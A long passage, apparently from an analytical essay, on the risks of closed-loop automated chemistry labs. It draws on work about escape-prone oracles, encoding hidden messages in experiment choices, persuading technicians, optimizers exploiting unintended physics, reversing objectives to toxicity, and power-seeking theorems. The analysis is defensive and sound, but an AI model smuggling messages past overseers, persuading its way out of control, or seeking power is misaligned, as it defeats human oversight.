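Software can also fail to match its specification. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) mentions that in the video game Super Mario, the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code. A player has only a handful of buttons, far fewer actions than the reactor has. A chemist worried about a similar bug could send all 10,000 recipes through the checker and the driver with the pumps disconnected. She could not test all 10^160 sequences of 40 recipes, but restarting the software between runs would make sequences matter much less.

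**Experiments do not interact.** The formula covers one experiment. The $80 figure adds up 40 of them, which is valid only if no run makes a later one more dangerous, for instance by leaving a solid in the tube.

### Replacing the objective

The earlier test kept the yield objective and widened the actions. The reverse test keeps the 10,000 recipes and replaces yield with something else.

Pilon and colleagues have run a harmless version of this test. In one RoboChem-Flex campaign, enzymes converted a starting material into a desired alcohol and an unwanted side product. After maximizing the alcohol, the researchers reused the data and set the optimizer to maximize the side product instead. Within three iterations, it found conditions that produced enough of the side product to study. The researchers had changed the loop's target without changing what the equipment could do.

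The settings limit what the loop can do even with a less sensible objective. If its objective were to maximize the department's bank balance, it would fit a surface relating the balance to the four settings and find mostly noise. The most it could do to raise the balance is use less catalyst. If its objective were to maximize the number of copies of itself, every experiment would return the same number, because no recipe makes a copy, and the loop would have no basis for preferring one recipe to another.

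An objective that rewards damage is more worrying, because some recipes do cause damage. If the loop scored each recipe by the pressure in the tube, it would move towards conditions that form a solid and block the flow. It could also waste time and catalyst without damaging anything. Forty runs at the longest residence time take about 33 hours, and at the highest catalyst loading they use ten times as much catalyst as at the lowest. Little starting material would be lost. Pilon and colleagues give 5 to 50 micromoles per run, so 40 runs of a compound with a molecular weight of 200 would use at most 0.4 grams.

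If the ingredients can form a toxic gas at 150 °C, an optimizer given a hostile objective may find that reaction too. The chemist therefore has to set the limits for the worst permitted reaction, even if the yield optimizer would be unlikely to choose it. Whether real laboratories set their limits that carefully is a separate question about accidents inside X.

The loop can't place orders itself, but the settings it chooses can still affect what the lab buys. If it uses the maximum amount of catalyst in every run, the bottle runs out sooner and a technician buys another. This influence is weak, since the technician decides what to buy and can ask why the bottle is empty.

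### How much a campaign can express

A choice among 10,000 equally available recipes can carry log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits of information, so forty choices can carry about 532 bits. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, that is enough to encode a message of about 111 characters, such as a request to postpone maintenance.

A Bayesian optimizer comes nowhere near this upper limit. Anyone with the same code, data and random seed could work out its next recipe in advance, so they learn nothing from the choice that they couldn't get from the results. A language model in the same position could in principle use the full capacity, but it would have to use experiments for the message that it could have used to improve yield, and its reader would have to know how the message was encoded.

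The resolution of the settings matters more here than for physical harm. With 100 levels per setting instead of ten, each recipe could carry 26.6 bits, twice as many, but a reaction at 121 °C is hardly more dangerous than one at 120 °C. A chemist who distrusted the optimizer could use a coarse grid and probably lose very little yield.

### Two ways to make an oracle safe

The closest formal precedent for choosing between restricted outputs and restricted goals concerns oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would earn its highest reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. They describe two designs meant to be safe even then.

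The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers its designers believe are safe. To build the list, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages. The oracle would still choose the answer that leads to its escape if it could, but the list excludes that answer.

The counterfactual oracle can give any answer, and its designers change the reward instead. Usually the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before anybody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The reward is

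R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and S is a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such score is −(F − o)². Only unread answers earn anything, and an unread answer can't influence anybody. The oracle therefore does best by giving the value it would expect if nobody ever saw its prediction.

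Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6 without a public prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 when people read that prediction. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do better by predicting 10.5, because the profit would then be exactly 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's public predictions are less accurate, but it isn't rewarded for making them come true.

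*Understanding Agent Incentives* explains that the design separates the oracle's incentive to influence the world from its ability to do so. The oracle can influence the world only when people read its answer, but influence could increase its reward only when the answer is erased and nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram in which the actual world has no effect on the reward.

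The two designs fail in different ways. The counterfactual oracle can still give a dangerous answer, so its safety depends on it actually pursuing the reward its designers wrote and on nobody being able to corrupt the automatic scoring. A low-bandwidth oracle can safely have almost any goal if the list of allowed answers is really safe. But it must not care about later rewards, because it could then spread a dangerous message over several answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, or 10 bits, when the designers trust messages of only 5 bits. The designers could split the question between two oracles, but if neither half can be checked alone, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

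For the reactor, X serves as the list of safe answers, if we treat a recipe as an answer and the equipment as its first recipient. This list is easier to justify than one made of sentences, because a chemist can often measure what a recipe does in a tube, while it is hard to predict what a sentence will do to a person. The warning about combined answers also applies, since a campaign of 40 safe recipes may not be safe if the experiments interact.

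The reactor also partly follows the counterfactual design, though nobody planned it. An instrument measures the yield before the chemist looks at the result, so her reaction can't change the score for that experiment. Her reaction could affect the score only if the objective counted later experiments, which she might add or cancel. An objective such as "the chemist's satisfaction with the campaign" would remove this protection, because a capable optimizer could then raise its score by choosing recipes that impress her.

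### The people who act on the results

A critic could still say that the risk has only moved from the machine to the people who use its results. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) makes this point about its own proposal for an AI that can influence the world only through a message. Blocking its other routes of influence confines the risk to the message, "which can still be very dangerous".

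For the reactor, I think the objection is weaker than it sounds if it is about manipulation. The chemist receives a table of recipes and yields. The instrument produces the yields, so the algorithm controls only which recipes appear. If she looks only at the recommended recipe, the algorithm's choice conveys at most 13.3 bits of information. She can also repeat the recipe to see whether it works.

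The objection is much stronger against an agent that writes text. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* could not operate the instrument directly, but it interpreted the results for the researchers. A page of 3,000 letters and spaces can carry about 14,000 bits, nearly 27 times the ceiling for the reactor's entire campaign, and the agent would not need a secret code to convey a message in it. The researchers had good reason to trust the main finding, because a separate analysis of the data reproduced the agent's ranking of the oxidants. A written argument for buying a new lamp would be harder to check.

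RoBridge has a similar gap. An agent can request a new arrangement of vials, including different chemicals, and attach notes for the technician. Nothing changes unless she approves the arrangement, but if she does, the set of possible experiments grows. An agent could therefore expand what it can do by persuading her, so she needs enough time and knowledge to refuse.

People can also do harm with accurate results. Pilon and colleagues repeated their best enzyme recipe at 200 times the original scale. Scaling up is routine and useful, but a reaction that stays cool in a narrow tube may overheat in a large vessel. A chemist might even choose a poison as the product to maximize, if the ingredients allowed it. The limit on h(x) covers only the milligrams that the reactor makes during the campaign, not what she does with the recipe afterwards.

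## Hazards and unintended effects within the permitted settings

A recipe for the reactor contains four numbers, but running it has many more than four effects. Heating the tube to 150 °C speeds up the intended reaction, but it also speeds up side reactions, raises the pressure and wears the seals. The outcome also depends on conditions that no recipe includes. *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control* (Peng, 2026) lists some that chemists notice when working by hand but often don't record as variables, such as humidity, the age of a reagent and clogging.

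Suppose five such conditions matter and each has three possible levels. Each recipe could then run under 243 combinations of conditions, so the list of 10,000 recipes covers 2.43 million physically different experiments. The worst-case limit in the reachability argument has to hold for all of them, but the chemist can estimate the harm only for those she has thought of.

### The evolved radio

An experiment in electronics produced effects that its designer had not thought of. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to have a computer algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors, plugged into a board of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination.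 The board had about 1,500 switches (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*). The algorithm could only turn these switches on or off.

Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which scores a set of random candidates, builds new ones by recombining and slightly altering the best, and repeats this for many generations. The computer tested each candidate on the real board. It set the switches, waited five milliseconds and then sampled the output 20 times over two milliseconds. For any frequency above 60 Hz, the score was

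score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 readings, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the output holds steady at the target of 25,000 Hz. Layzell included the first term because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation had no early successes to improve on. That term also let a circuit earn points for a strong output even if the output was noise.

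Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating stably. Their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell conclude, with some caution, that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of the test, so the circuits scored well. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. They fed the circuit through an open switch, which provided the very high resistance that a radio of this kind needs. As evidence for the high resistance, Bird and Layzell report that the output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when a hand came near.

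Other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The algorithm had a narrow objective and could output only switch settings, but it produced circuits that used radio signals from outside the system Layzell intended. It didn't plan this, because a genetic algorithm has no model of radios or computers and only keeps the settings that score well. The signals were still a means to the objective, in the sense used earlier for harm, because the circuits would have scored worse with the computers switched off. An optimizer can therefore come to depend on something outside its intended system without representing it.

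The flow reactor gives an optimizer much less room for this. It has 10^4 combinations of settings, compared with some 10^451 for about 1,500 switches. Each combination of switches also made a different circuit, whereas changing the recipe leaves the reactor's pumps and tubing as they were. But something similar could happen on a small scale. Suppose hot mixtures dissolve a little metal from a steel fitting, and the metal happens to catalyze the reaction. The loop would then favor recipes that corrode the fitting, and the chemist would see only a good yield.

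*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) had already reported a similar effect inside a single chip. By setting 1,800 bits that configured one corner of the chip, a genetic algorithm produced a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Some parts of the chip had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

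The chip's design also ensured that no setting of the 1,800 bits could damage it, not even the one that worked in a way nobody had intended. So a limit on a particular harm can hold however strangely the system behaves, provided someone has shown that it holds for the hardware itself.

### Runaway reactions and other accidents

Chemical reactors rarely have such a guarantee. In a runaway reaction, a mixture produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. The heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. By a common rule of thumb, the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, while cooling increases only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and its surroundings.

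Suppose a reaction produces 10 watts at 100 °C, and a jacket around the vessel, held at 90 °C, removes 1 watt for each degree the mixture is hotter than the jacket. At 100 °C, heating and cooling balance. If a disturbance warms the mixture to 105 °C, it produces 14.1 watts and loses 15, so it cools down again. At 112 °C, it produces 23 watts and loses 22, so it keeps getting hotter. Over most of a reactor's range, warming the jacket by one degree hardly matters, but here, warming it to 91 °C turns a stable reaction into a runaway. The mixture then produces more heat than it loses at every temperature, so it heats up until the starting material runs out or something breaks.

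Narrow tubes lose heat quickly, which makes this less likely in a flow reactor than in a large vessel. Other accidents begin with a mixture that forms something unexpected, or with equipment that fails. Conventional laboratories have recorded all of these:

- **Too much of a known hazard.** In 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University made roughly 100 times the laboratory's informal limit of an explosive compound. It detonated, and the student lost three fingers. R&D World reports that federal investigators found no written policy on how much researchers could safely make.
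- **An unexpected product.** In 2017 a reaction at the University of Bristol unintentionally produced a powerful explosive. Emergency services destroyed it in a controlled explosion and nobody was hurt, according to The Analytical Scientist.
- **An ignition source nobody controlled.** At the University of Hawaii, static electricity ignited a pressurized tank containing hydrogen and oxygen, and a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. The University of Houston's *incidentally reporting lab incidents* adds that the university faced a fine of $115,500.
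- **Equipment failure.** The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *incident examples* include a faulty hot plate and the failure of a pressure vessel.

A fixed list of settings would have helped most at Texas Tech, because a program that checks quantities would have enforced the informal limit. It would have helped in Bristol only if somebody had foreseen the product and excluded the recipes that form it. It would not have prevented the spark in Hawaii, because the spark was not a setting.

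None of these accidents involved a closed-loop laboratory, and the literature on such laboratories mostly describes accidents that might happen. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile laboratory robots, points out that their usual sensors can miss a dropped vial or a small spill. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou et al., 2026) warns that a fire could be more severe near robots that carry lithium batteries. A policy review, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, names toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry, but notes that small quantities limit the scale of most incidents. Small quantities offer less protection in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply.

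A low number of recorded accidents would be weak evidence that closed-loop laboratories are safe, because few of these laboratories exist. Even for ordinary academic laboratories, Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer* says the data are too poor to understand the hazards fully.

Automation also removes a safeguard. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for closed-loop laboratories, observes that a trained chemist recognizes the signs of an approaching runaway reaction and intervenes. Without a chemist in the room, the equipment has to do this. The framework continuously monitors the experiment and restricts how fast it can approach a limit. Suppose the limit is 120 °C and the rule allows the remaining margin to shrink by at most a tenth per minute. At 100 °C the mixture may warm by 2 °C per minute, at 115 °C by only 0.5 °C, and at 120 °C not at all. If a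 command would break the rule, the controller changes it just enough to comply. This catches dangers that a check on the recipe would miss, but only if the sensor works and the cooling is strong enough to keep warming within the rule.

### Safe Bayesian optimization

These protections all need a limit that is known in advance. Often the chemist knows only that a few mild recipes are safe and has to find the limit during the campaign. Safe Bayesian optimization is designed for this situation. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, dates from 2015, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines whether its guarantee holds in practice.

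SafeOpt starts with a set of settings known to be safe. It also needs a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the safety-related quantity can change as the settings change. In the basic version, this quantity is the same one that the algorithm is maximizing, and it has to stay above a threshold. A chemist would more likely want to keep pressure below a limit, which reverses the signs. A new setting x′ then counts as safe if some setting x that is already safe satisfies

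u(x) + L × d(x, x′) ≤ limit

Here u(x) is the upper confidence bound on the pressure at x, L is the Lipschitz constant, and d is the distance between the two settings.

Suppose the pressure limit is 10 bar, the pressure can rise by at most 0.2 bar per degree, and the upper bound at 80 °C is 5 bar. The pressure at 100 °C can't be above 9 bar, so the algorithm may run that setting. At 110 °C the pressure might be 11 bar, so the algorithm can't run that setting yet, but a low enough reading at 100 °C would allow it. At each step, the algorithm runs the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. If the assumptions hold, there is a high probability, chosen in advance, that it never runs an unsafe setting. It may miss the best recipe if reaching it requires first running settings that the algorithm can't show to be safe.

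The guarantee depends on the confidence bound, which SafeOpt computes as the surrogate's prediction plus β standard deviations. The multiplier β has to be large enough for the bound to hold at every setting throughout the campaign. The theoretical formula for β requires an upper limit on how large and uneven the true function is, measured in a way that depends on the kernel. Hardly anyone can derive that limit from what they know about an experiment. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they know of uses a rule of thumb instead, usually a constant β, and that this voids the guarantee.

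The choice of β can decide whether a recipe runs. Suppose the surrogate predicts 7 bar at 110 °C with a standard deviation of 0.4 bar. With β set to 2, the upper bound is 7.8 bar, so the pressure at 120 °C should be at most 9.8 bar and the algorithm may run the 120 °C recipe. If the valid β is 5, the upper bound is 9 bar, so the pressure at 120 °C might reach 11 bar and the algorithm should not run the recipe. The rule-of-thumb value of 2 may still be safe, but the probability that it is safe is unknown.

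Fiedler and colleagues propose two main repairs. One computes β from newer and tighter bounds, which restores the guarantee but still requires the limit on the true function. The other, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, needs only the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the measurement error. For example, if the pressure changes by at most 0.2 bar per °C, and a gauge accurate to within 0.3 bar reads 7 bar at 110 °C, then the pressure at 120 °C is at most 9.3 bar, whatever the surrogate predicts. In simulations, this method was safe and found better results than the existing methods on several kinds of function. A variant extends it to problems with more variables.

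An engineer can often estimate a Lipschitz constant for the pressure of a heated solvent. Estimating one for the runaway reaction is much harder, because a one-degree difference in jacket temperature changed the final temperature enormously. A correct constant would be so large that no untested setting would count as safe, and a smaller one would void the guarantee again. The method also protects only against dangers the laboratory measures. If a recipe gives off a toxic gas and there is no gas sensor, the algorithm may classify the recipe as safe.

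### When the measurement is wrong

The objective still determines which of the permitted recipes run. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 recipes are dangerous. Forty recipes picked at random would include at least one of them only about 8 percent of the time. But if the dangerous recipes are hot and concentrated, and hot, concentrated recipes give high yields, a yield optimizer will move directly toward them.

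The loop also responds to measured rather than true yields, so measurement errors affect which experiments it runs next. Suppose 40 recipes all have a true yield of 60 percent, and the instrument's random error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest reading will average about 71 percent, but the recipe that produced it ranks first by chance, and a repeat will probably give something near 60.

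Systematic errors are worse because repeating the experiment reproduces them. If the detector can't distinguish a side product from the product, the loop will learn to make the side product. Peng proves that better algorithms can't fix this, because no algorithm's average squared error can be lower than the variation in the true quantity that its measurements leave unexplained. If a reading of 80 comes equally often from true yields of 80 and 60, the best estimate is 70, which is always wrong by 10 points. Improving on that requires another measurement, such as one from a second instrument that separates the two products.

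### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how much can depend on the measurement. Its robots mix and heat powders to make crystalline materials that databases predict to be stable. They measure each product by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software uses the pattern to work out which compounds are present and in what proportions. If the target makes up half of the product or less, an algorithm can propose another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

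Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. Five were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab's team had classed as successes. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the pattern very poorly. The databases had predicted crystals in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions, but in known materials of the same composition the metals are mixed at random over those positions. In 24 cases there was no evidence for the predicted ordering, which would have made the material new. X-ray diffraction sometimes can't distinguish the two arrangements.

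A-Lab's team reanalysed the patterns by hand and published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). It confirms 36 of 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. It also removes one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and explains that "new" had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The two sides are partly counting different things, because the corrected paper accepts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Most of A-Lab's syntheses stand under that definition, but the claim of 41 materials new to science does not hold. A later database search, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, found that other researchers had already made or hypothesized all 43 materials in the original report, two of which were made with human help.

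This was faulty measurement and interpretation, and there is no sign that the algorithm exploited the fault. That would have required the loop to learn which recipes produced false positives in the X-ray analysis and choose more of them. But 30 of the 36 confirmed materials came from recipes that models had proposed from the published literature, before any feedback from A-Lab's own results. With the evolved radio, by contrast, the genetic algorithm selected circuits over many generations for a score that noise could raise.

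A loop that stops at the first apparent success can end on a false one even if it hasn't learned to produce them. Suppose each failed recipe has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success. Across five failed recipes, the chance of at least one false success is about 23 percent.

Later work still automates the analysis but checks it more. In the campaign described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), researchers rechecked every X-ray pattern by hand. The software had identified the main compounds correctly but had missed some minor impurities and sometimes fitted several compounds to a single peak. Novelty also remains difficult. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports attempts to make 34 predicted materials, three of which both had the predicted ordered structure and had not appeared in the literature before.

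### Reversing the objective

In the enzyme campaign described earlier, the RoboChem-Flex researchers switched the objective from a product to a side product without causing harm. The same change is much more serious when the output is itself dangerous information. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their company's software for proposing new drug molecules normally penalized predicted toxicity. As an exercise for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, they rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules predicted to be more toxic.

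As before, the software could only write down molecular structures. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the exercise caused no physical harm, and their toxicities were only predictions. Making such a substance would take skill and materials that the software didn't supply. But the list was hazardous, and it came from a program whose ordinary outputs looked harmless.

A closed-loop laboratory with a reversed objective could add real measurements to a list like that. Limits on the recipes don't cover what people do with the results, so the laboratory also has to control who can change the objective and who can read the results.

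## Why repeated one-shot choices give no reason to seek power

A loop with a reversed objective still chooses whatever directly raises its score. It doesn't first stockpile catalyst or make itself harder to switch off. One explanation is that preparation helps only if an action now changes what is possible later, and in the reactor as described so far, no action does.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

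Mathematicians call a choice like this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. In each round, a gambler chooses which machine to play from a row of machines with unknown payouts. Each pull pays something and gives the gambler some evidence about that machine. All the machines are still available in the next round, whatever the gambler chose.

A Markov decision process is a more general model, in which choices can change the situation. The decision-maker picks an action in the current state, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on that state and action. In chess, for example, the state is the position, and a player who loses her queen can't use it ten moves later. Each state brings a reward, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next result counts, and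 if it is close to 1, distant results count almost as much as the next one.

Choosing recipes for the reactor is a bandit problem if rinsing returns the tube to the same condition after every recipe, the bottles hold enough for any 40 recipes, and each recipe uses exactly one experiment. The number of experiments left falls by one whichever recipe the algorithm picks, so no choice can save any.

### Measuring power

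Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it for a given state, they draw a reward function at random, find the best total reward that the decision-maker could get from that state, and average over all the draws. They write the result in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

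R is the reward function, and V*(s) is the total discounted reward of the best plan starting in state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the decision-maker is already in s and had no control over that reward. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into an average per step.

The theory was written for AI agents in general, so applying it to the reactor requires choosing what counts as a state. A bandit's physical state never changes, so we define the state as the recipe the reactor has just run. Suppose the reactor has only three recipes, A, B and C, with rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. After A, the best plan is to run C from then on, which is worth 0.8γ + 0.8γ² + …, or 0.8γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying this by (1 − γ) / γ gives 0.8. The same plan is available after B and after C, so the result is 0.8 there too.

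If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the highest of three rewards averages 3/4, so POWER is 3/4 after every recipe. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that no state's POWER can exceed the average of the highest reward. They also prove that a state reaches this maximum if the decision-maker can move from it to any state in one step with certainty, and can stay in any state by repeating an action. They rank actions by the POWER of the states that follow, so all the recipes in the reactor tie. They would still tie with 10,000 recipes, when POWER is 0.9999 after each one.

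The result does not depend on averaging over random rewards, so it also holds when the chemist knows the objective. For any single reward function, whether it scores yield, impurity or the department's funds, the best continuation is the same after every recipe. The algorithm therefore has no reason to choose a recipe for the position it leads to.

The formula adds up rewards, but the chemist wants the single best recipe the campaign can find. Tarsney's definition of power suits that goal better because it concerns final outcomes, and it gives the same answer. If the outcome is the recipe the chemist ends up using, all 10,000 recipes remain possible after any experiment, so no experiment leaves more of them open than another.

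Small departures from a perfect bandit matter little if they are reversible. Turner and colleagues show that when two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. Suppose recipe C leaves a residue that the next run clears, so the reactor can't run C twice in a row. With γ at 0.9, POWER can differ by at most 0.1. It is actually about 0.706 after C and 0.711 after A or B.

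### A reactor that can break

Suppose the algorithm can also choose a fourth setting, which permanently breaks the reactor. A working reactor can now lead to any of four states, so its POWER is the average of the highest of four random rewards, 4/5. This is higher than before because some reward functions give the broken state the highest reward, and a working reactor can always be broken. A broken reactor can only stay broken, so its POWER is the average of a single random reward, 1/2. Running A, B or C therefore seeks more POWER than breaking the reactor, and breaking it is the best choice for only a quarter of reward functions.

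The one-quarter figure doesn't depend on the rewards being independent or evenly spread. Any four different rewards, such as 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The broken state gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best plan keeps the reactor working.

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of the other, with all the same possibilities under different labels. For every assignment that favors the smaller part, swapping the labels produces one that favors the larger part. So at least as many assignments favor the larger part, and usually more do. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over"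 state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, the best long-run plan avoids the ghost, even though most of these functions don't resemble the game's real score.

With 10,000 recipes and one way to break the reactor, breaking it is best for only one assignment in 10,001. A loop that plans ahead would then have a reason to protect its equipment, even though nobody changed its objective or gave it a survival instinct.

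An older theorem also depends on resources carrying over from one step to the next. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent strips a region it doesn't care about whenever the resources will do more for its goals elsewhere, since it can use them in the next step. In the bandit reactor, by contrast, catalyst that one recipe leaves unused doesn't widen the choice of later recipes.

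The route with more POWER is not always the better one. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one route leads to three possible end states and has a POWER of 3/4, while a more direct route leads to two of the same three and has a POWER of 2/3. Yet the direct route is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because the longer one is better only when the third end state is the best. A laboratory agent might likewise skip a purchase that would widen its options if its best option is already available.

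### Changing the goal without adding options

Chemists can easily give the loop a new purpose, as the RoboChem-Flex team did when they switched its target from an alcohol to the alcohol's side product. So being built for one purpose doesn't explain why the loop doesn't seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call this property retargetability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever its reward settings make it favor A, some swap of the rewards makes it favor B. If n different swaps work, and each gives a different result, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. The result covers any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes, including those that choose badly.

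One of their examples is a bandit algorithm choosing the first move in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. There are five possible moves: up, down, left, right and jump. The algorithm tries moves, records their rewards and settles on the one that looks best. At least four times as many reward settings lead it to one of the other four moves as to "down". An algorithm that moves down whatever the rewards is not retargetable.

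By the same reasoning, an ideal optimizer for the reactor would be extremely retargetable. For each objective that leads it to one recipe, there are 9,999 swaps that each lead it to a different one. A real Bayesian optimizer is less retargetable, because swapping yields between distant recipes produces a jagged pattern, which violates the surrogate's assumption that similar recipes have similar yields. It can still switch between quantities that vary smoothly, such as yield, purity and the amount of a side product, which are the goals a chemist is likely to give it.

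So the loop is easy to redirect, but it has no larger set of outcomes that it could reach only by gaining power first. *Montezuma's Revenge* does, because far more combinations of rooms and items are possible outside the first room than inside it. An agent that can reach those combinations and whose reward depends on where it ends up will leave the first room under most reward functions. The reactor has no equivalent of leaving the room, since every recipe is available from the start.

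A procedure's choices depend on whether rewards attach to moves or to the outcomes they lead to. Suppose every first move except "down" kills the player. A procedure that scores moves still avoids "down" under most settings, since "down" is one of five moves. A procedure that scores final outcomes chooses "down" under most settings, because nearly all the outcomes require staying alive. A loop that scores one experiment at a time is like the first procedure. This does no harm in a bandit, but in a reactor that can break, the loop's scoring doesn't favor protecting the equipment.

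Turner and Tadepalli remark that retargetability over actions "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful" than retargetability over final outcomes. The first point supports the case for closed-loop laboratories, but these laboratories are probably more useful than the second suggests, since loops that choose one experiment at a time have cut a five-hour reaction to two minutes.

### Objections to the theorems

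Thorstad's objections to the theorems target the argument that advanced AI would disempower humanity. They are much weaker against the claim that a bandit problem gives an agent no reason to seek power.

One objection is that the theorems don't prove what the argument for catastrophe requires, because they concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also suggest that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but only as a conjecture. Thorstad also points out that an agent can have more POWER without threatening anybody, because POWER only measures how well placed the agent is to achieve its goals, and its goal might be to benefit humanity. A chemist can accept all of this and still find the theorems useful, because she wants to know whether the loop has any reason to protect its position, which is much closer to what they address.

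Another objection is that an agent acts on the reward function it has, so facts about the reassigned versions don't directly show what it will do. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert". They would be relevant if designers could easily have ended up with one of those versions, but that needs an argument. The objection weakens the figure of one quarter for the breakable reactor, because the chemist knows that the objective is yield and has no use for a count of other objectives. She can work out directly that breaking the reactor is bad for yield while experiments remain, since a broken reactor yields nothing. The objection doesn't affect the result for the bandit, which holds for each reward function separately and involves no counting.

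In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose the reactor has three recipes and, instead of a single broken state, nine idle states that it can move freely among but never leave. For three-quarters of reward functions, the best of the 12 states is then an idle one, so most reward functions favor giving up experiments permanently.

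A defender of the theorems could answer in two ways, and Thorstad thinks both create problems. If the defender accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers could make those agents safe by offering it. If the defender replies that a sensible agent would see that the nine idle states are much the same, then counting states was never a reliable guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

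I think the second answer is right and counts against the one-quarter figure. The person who draws the diagram decides whether a broken pump, a broken heater and a cracked tube are three states or one, and all three give a yield of zero. For the bandit, how she divides the states doesn't matter. She could split each recipe into a hundred finer ones, and as long as all of them stayed available, no recipe would lead to a better position than any other.

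Thorstad also raises a "wise fool" problem. The theorems are about agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet they model these agents with simple reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards alone and does no moral reasoning. The objection has less force for a laboratory's reaction optimizer, which is a simple procedure that responds to a number. A simple model describes it better than it would describe a superintelligence.

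### What carries over is knowledge

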